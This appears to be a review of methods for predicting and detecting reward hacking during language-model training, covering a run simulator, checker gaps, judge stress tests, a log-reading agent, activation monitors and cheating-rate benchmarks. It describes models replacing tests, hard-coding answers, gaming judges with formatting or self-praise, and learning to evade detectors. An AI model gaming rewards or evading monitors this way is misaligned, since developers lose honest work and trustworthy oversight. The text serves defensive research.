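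SimHack therefore simulates the run. It tracks three probabilities for each prompt instead of the model's billions of parameters. These are the probabilities that the policy's response will be correct, hacking or something else.

1. Sample responses from the initial policy to estimate the starting probabilities for every prompt.
2. Pick the prompts that the recipe would use at the next step, and draw the planned number of outcomes for each from its current probabilities.
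3. Use a learned rule to update the probabilities for all prompts, including those not in the batch.
4. Repeat until the end of the planned run and record the onset.
5. Run the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The learned rule works on an offset $\Delta$, with one value for correct responses and one for hacking. An offset multiplies the initial odds of that outcome against "other" by $e^{\Delta}$. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

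$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t.$$

Here $\eta$ follows the learning rate, $b_t$ adds new change, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both $b_t$ and $A_t$ depend on the sampled outcomes, and each correct or hacking response counts in proportion to its GRPO advantage. Each prompt has two short lists of learned numbers, one for how strongly it influences other prompts and one for how strongly it responds to them. This avoids learning a separate number for each of nearly a million pairs of prompts.

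In an invented example, a policy's responses to a prompt are initially 20% correct, 2% hacking and 78% other. The policy has just earned rewards for cheating on other prompts, and the rule gives $b = 1$ for hacking and $b = 0.2$ for correct responses, with $\eta = 1$. Both offsets start at zero, so they become 1 and 0.2. The new weights are $0.02\,e^{1} = 0.054$ for hacking, $0.2\,e^{0.2} = 0.244$ for correct and 0.78 for other. Dividing by their sum, 1.079, gives 5.0%, 22.6% and 72.3%. The table repeats the update with the same $b$ and with $A = 0.1$ for hacking and 0 for correct responses.

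| Updates | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 78% |
| 1 | 23% | 5% | 72% |
| 2 | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| 3 | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 4 | 13% | 63% | 24% |

Honest success rises at first and then falls as hacking replaces it. In an actual simulation, $A$ and $b$ change at every step with the new samples, so hacking starts at different times in repeated simulations.

### How good the predictions are

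To fit and test the simulator, Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the small model under one recipe. They then used it to predict the onset in the larger model under eight recipes, which differed in learning rate, prompt order or number of responses per prompt. Each of the eight recipes had ten real runs. For comparison, they used five of the ten runs to predict the other five, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

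| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset, averaged over recipes | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation with the true order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Penalty for errors about early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

SimHack's simulations can predict the onset of hacking better than real runs of the same recipe because the onset varies so much between runs. The median of five runs poorly predicts the median of another five, whereas SimHack can average over 100 simulations. One of the eight recipes had a lower learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with no error, presumably because its runs ended before hacking took over. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for real runs.

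The last row scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached their onset. The score penalises a prediction that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. A developer who wants to know how long a run can safely last needs this step more than the median. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting it, doing better than the five real runs on four recipes and worse on three.

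The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so the method saves GPU time only if a developer wants to compare several recipes. The 133 hours exclude the first step, in which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each prompt. That came to about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as an average training run of the larger model would generate at their default settings.

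They then used SimHack to choose a curriculum, the order in which training presents the prompts. They picked four of their own candidates for which SimHack predicted a late onset, and ran these alongside four standard curricula. Simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight. On average, the onset came 96.6% later with the chosen curricula than with the standard ones, and the rate of honest solutions before the onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. This may be because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when honest solutions are scarce. That explanation would fit the results of Wu and Tang.

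A later onset gives a developer more useful training, but the loophole earns as much reward as before. SimHack also requires a known loophole and a working detector. Fitting it needs a label for every rollout in the reference runs, and an exploit that also fooled the real tests would count as a correct solution. A developer who can label hacks this reliably could often repair the reward instead. Deng and colleagues reply that environments are becoming too complex for anyone to close every loophole in advance. The evidence for SimHack comes from two simple loopholes and two sizes of one model family, and the predicted runs must draw prompts from the same pool as the reference runs.

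### Comparing two checkers during the run

For coding tasks, the simplest signal of reward hacking during training is the gap between the scores from a loose checker and a strict one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures this gap across training runs. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and the researchers could not get high rates of hacking in any run they could feasibly study. Some of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the loose checker's sparse tests had missed.

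Those programs are false alarms for someone trying to detect hacking, but they still reveal a misspecified reward, because the loose checker gave full marks to wrong programs. The signal relies on the strict checker as ground truth, so a fault that both checkers share produces no gap between their results.

### Changing the format to see whether the score survives

Few tasks outside coding and mathematics have a strict checker. The stress test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* works with any judge that can score an altered response. It rewrites each response in two ways. Format changes turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headings but keep the meaning. Content changes paraphrase the text or extract its main points but keep the layout. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ are the average drops in score, each over five rewrites,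 the test statistic is

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer that loses 0.31 points from reformatting and 0.05 from changes to its content has a $G$ of 0.86. One that loses 0.08 and 0.15 has a $G$ of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.6, only the first would raise an alarm. The ratio becomes unreliable when both drops are small, which is likely for a good answer and a sound judge, since a faithful paraphrase should hardly change the score.

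In simulated control, the equivalent test is to alter the physics slightly. If a policy then loses its high reward, it was probably exploiting a bug in the simulation.

The paper combines this test with two other detectors, one for a weakening link between the judge's scores and human ratings and one for correct answers with invalid reasoning. For language models, human raters supplied the ground truth by labelling 1,200 pairs of responses from training with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. Averaged across eight combinations of task and judge, 72% of the alarms were correct and the detectors caught 76% of the gaming. The paper's headline figures, 74.2% and 78.6%, match the best of the eight combinations.

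The detectors' false-alarm rate was 6.2%, and it rose to 18.3% when the reformatted versions failed an automatic check that their meaning had not changed. Using only reformatted versions that passed a stricter check lowered the rate to 3.1%, but the detectors then caught only 71.3% of the gaming.

These rates look better in the test than they would early in a real run, because about 17% of the labelled responses were gaming the judge. If only 1% had been, the same detectors would have produced about eight false alarms for every correct one. A single alarm near the start of training is therefore weak evidence, but a rise in alarms between checkpoints is much stronger.

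The detector that tracks agreement with human ratings gave the earliest warnings. During training against GPT-4, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. Across all conditions, the median warning came three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's responses less than half the time. According to the paper, monitoring needs no further human labels after an initial calibration, but tracking agreement with people seems to require new ratings from them.

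### Finding the onset in the logs of rubric-based training

The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds a known fault to the reward so that researchers can tell when gaming begins. Human raters can label a response as gaming but cannot easily identify when it started. In the testbed, one judge scores each response against a rubric, and a second adds 0.5 points if the response has a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with one of these features, on either instruction-following or medical prompts. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

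The reference onset is the first step at which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses that have the feature are both high. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common onset step. In the six runs, the onset fell between steps 68 and 478.

Neither signal measures response quality, so the onset only shows when the feature spread. Separate benchmarks showed that the responses often got worse. Training on the medical prompts without a bonus raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

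The testbed also suggests which faults a policy will exploit first. Using the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers divided the odds that a good response had a given feature by the odds that a poor one did. This ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09 for the three features that took over by step 116. For self-praise, it was 0.53 on the instruction prompts, where the feature took over at step 478, and 0.57 on the medical prompts, where it took over at step 460. The rank correlation between the ratio and the onset step is −0.83. This comes from only six runs, but the explanation is plausible, because a feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common when training rewards those answers.

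The researchers built a language-model agent to find when the reward hacking began without knowing the fault. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a feature that might explain the rising score, counts that feature over time and then narrows down the step at which the count began to rise sharply. The table compares the agent with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that judges each step separately.

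| Detector | Total error, in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 120 over six runs | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Sonnet | 269 over six runs | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Opus | 274 over six runs | 0 |
| Claude Code, using Haiku | 420 over six runs | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 |

The agent's average error was 20 steps, mostly from one run in which the feature spread slowly and the reference onset was uncertain by more than 100 steps. The simple monitor missed the change in half the runs, probably because a single response with a blessing or some self-praise does not look suspicious. The change becomes obvious only when early and late responses are compared.

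All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate. The two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus would have been a natural test for false alarms. Each run also had one strong, artificial bias, while a real judge may have several weaker ones that overlap.

### Reading the model's activations

A model's internal activations might reveal reward hacking even when its text looks harmless. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations of the last four layers into features, then trained a simple classifier on these features to tell the two versions apart. The classifier's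 output, averaged over words and layers, estimates the probability that a response is reward hacking.

They then tested the monitor on versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, which the classifier had not seen. With GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers as ground truth, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.96 for every version trained on some hacking examples. It was 1.0 for the ordinary versions, which means the monitor's judgements matched GPT-4o's completely.

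This is weaker evidence against false alarms than it looks, because the classifier had learned from activations of those same ordinary versions. Every other version mixed the same two datasets, so any difference between the datasets, such as answer length or tone, could have helped the classifier separate them. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test a harmless model fine-tuned on other data, which might raise many alarms. They also studied models that had finished fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether the monitor would detect hacking as it emerges during training.

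Wu and Tang tracked activations during training. They wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, unrelated to code, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other did not. They computed the average difference in activations across 60 of the pairs, then measured how far the activations for each coding response pointed in that direction. This score separated hacking from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for similar directions for wordiness, formality and code style. The responses were easy to label because anyone can see in the code whether a response has replaced the tests.

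The average score rose along with the hacking rate but stayed flat in runs where the models could not modify the tests, which is evidence that training alone does not raise it. Nearly all the hacking was of one blatant kind, though, so the same direction might miss something less obvious, such as flattery.

Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that training on a misspecified reward also makes a model's written reasoning less informative to a monitor.

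Wu and Tang then subtracted the shortcut score from the reward during training, which rewards the policy for evading the detector, as Pan and colleagues had warned. Deng and colleagues cite this risk as one reason to try to predict hacking in advance. The stress tests lost some accuracy against outputs designed to evade them, and the share of alarms that were correct fell to 65.9%. A developer who wants to keep a detector reliable can use it only to raise alarms and leave it out of the training reward.

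### From an alarm to a fault in the reward

An alarm flags the policy's behaviour, but the reward may not be the cause. As in cases of goal misgeneralisation, the developer should first check whether the bad responses earned more reward than good ones to the same prompts.

Next, the developer has to find the property that earned the reward. The stress test largely identifies it already, since it raises an alarm only after a change of format has lowered the score. The log-reading agent names a feature and gives examples, and the developer can check that feature by removing it from the responses and scoring them again. An activation monitor gives only a probability, so someone has to read the flagged responses to find what they have in common.

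It also helps to know which prompts started the spread of hacking. SimHack learns numbers that estimate how strongly a hack on one prompt raises the rate of hacking on others. In the runs with visible example tests, the prompt ranked highest by these estimates had led to a program that returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than genuine but incorrect attempts that happened to pass the examples, but it later became dominant. Ranking the prompts by how often they produced a hack would have picked out the wrong ones.

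The final test is to repair the suspected fault and train again from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began. If hacking no longer spreads, the fault was probably the cause. One repeat is not conclusive, because the onset of hacking varies so much between runs of the same recipe that it might just have come later in the second run.

### Hacking rates of released models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published hacking rates for models already on the market. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%. The tests used 25 scenarios in which an AI agent could cheat. Since 0.8% of 25 is less than one, the figures must come from repeated attempts at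 each scenario.

Gray Swan attributes much of this behaviour to training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the company's view that when a check decides the reward, training can teach a model to satisfy the check and skip the task. But the benchmark measures policies and does not score outcomes with the developers' rewards, so it cannot show how those rewards rank honest work and cheating. A low cheating rate could come from a sound reward, from a flawed reward in a run that stopped before cheating began, or from later training that discouraged cheating. A high rate might come from a single bad environment among thousands of good ones.

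Comparing related models before and after reinforcement learning gives better evidence of the effect of training. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a hacking rate of 0.6% without reinforcement learning and 13.9% with it. Hacking also became rarer when the test environment was harder to exploit, so even a fixed policy's hacking rate depends on the environment. Outside testers seldom have access to the training environments and rewarded rollouts they would need to identify which reward caused an increase in hacking.
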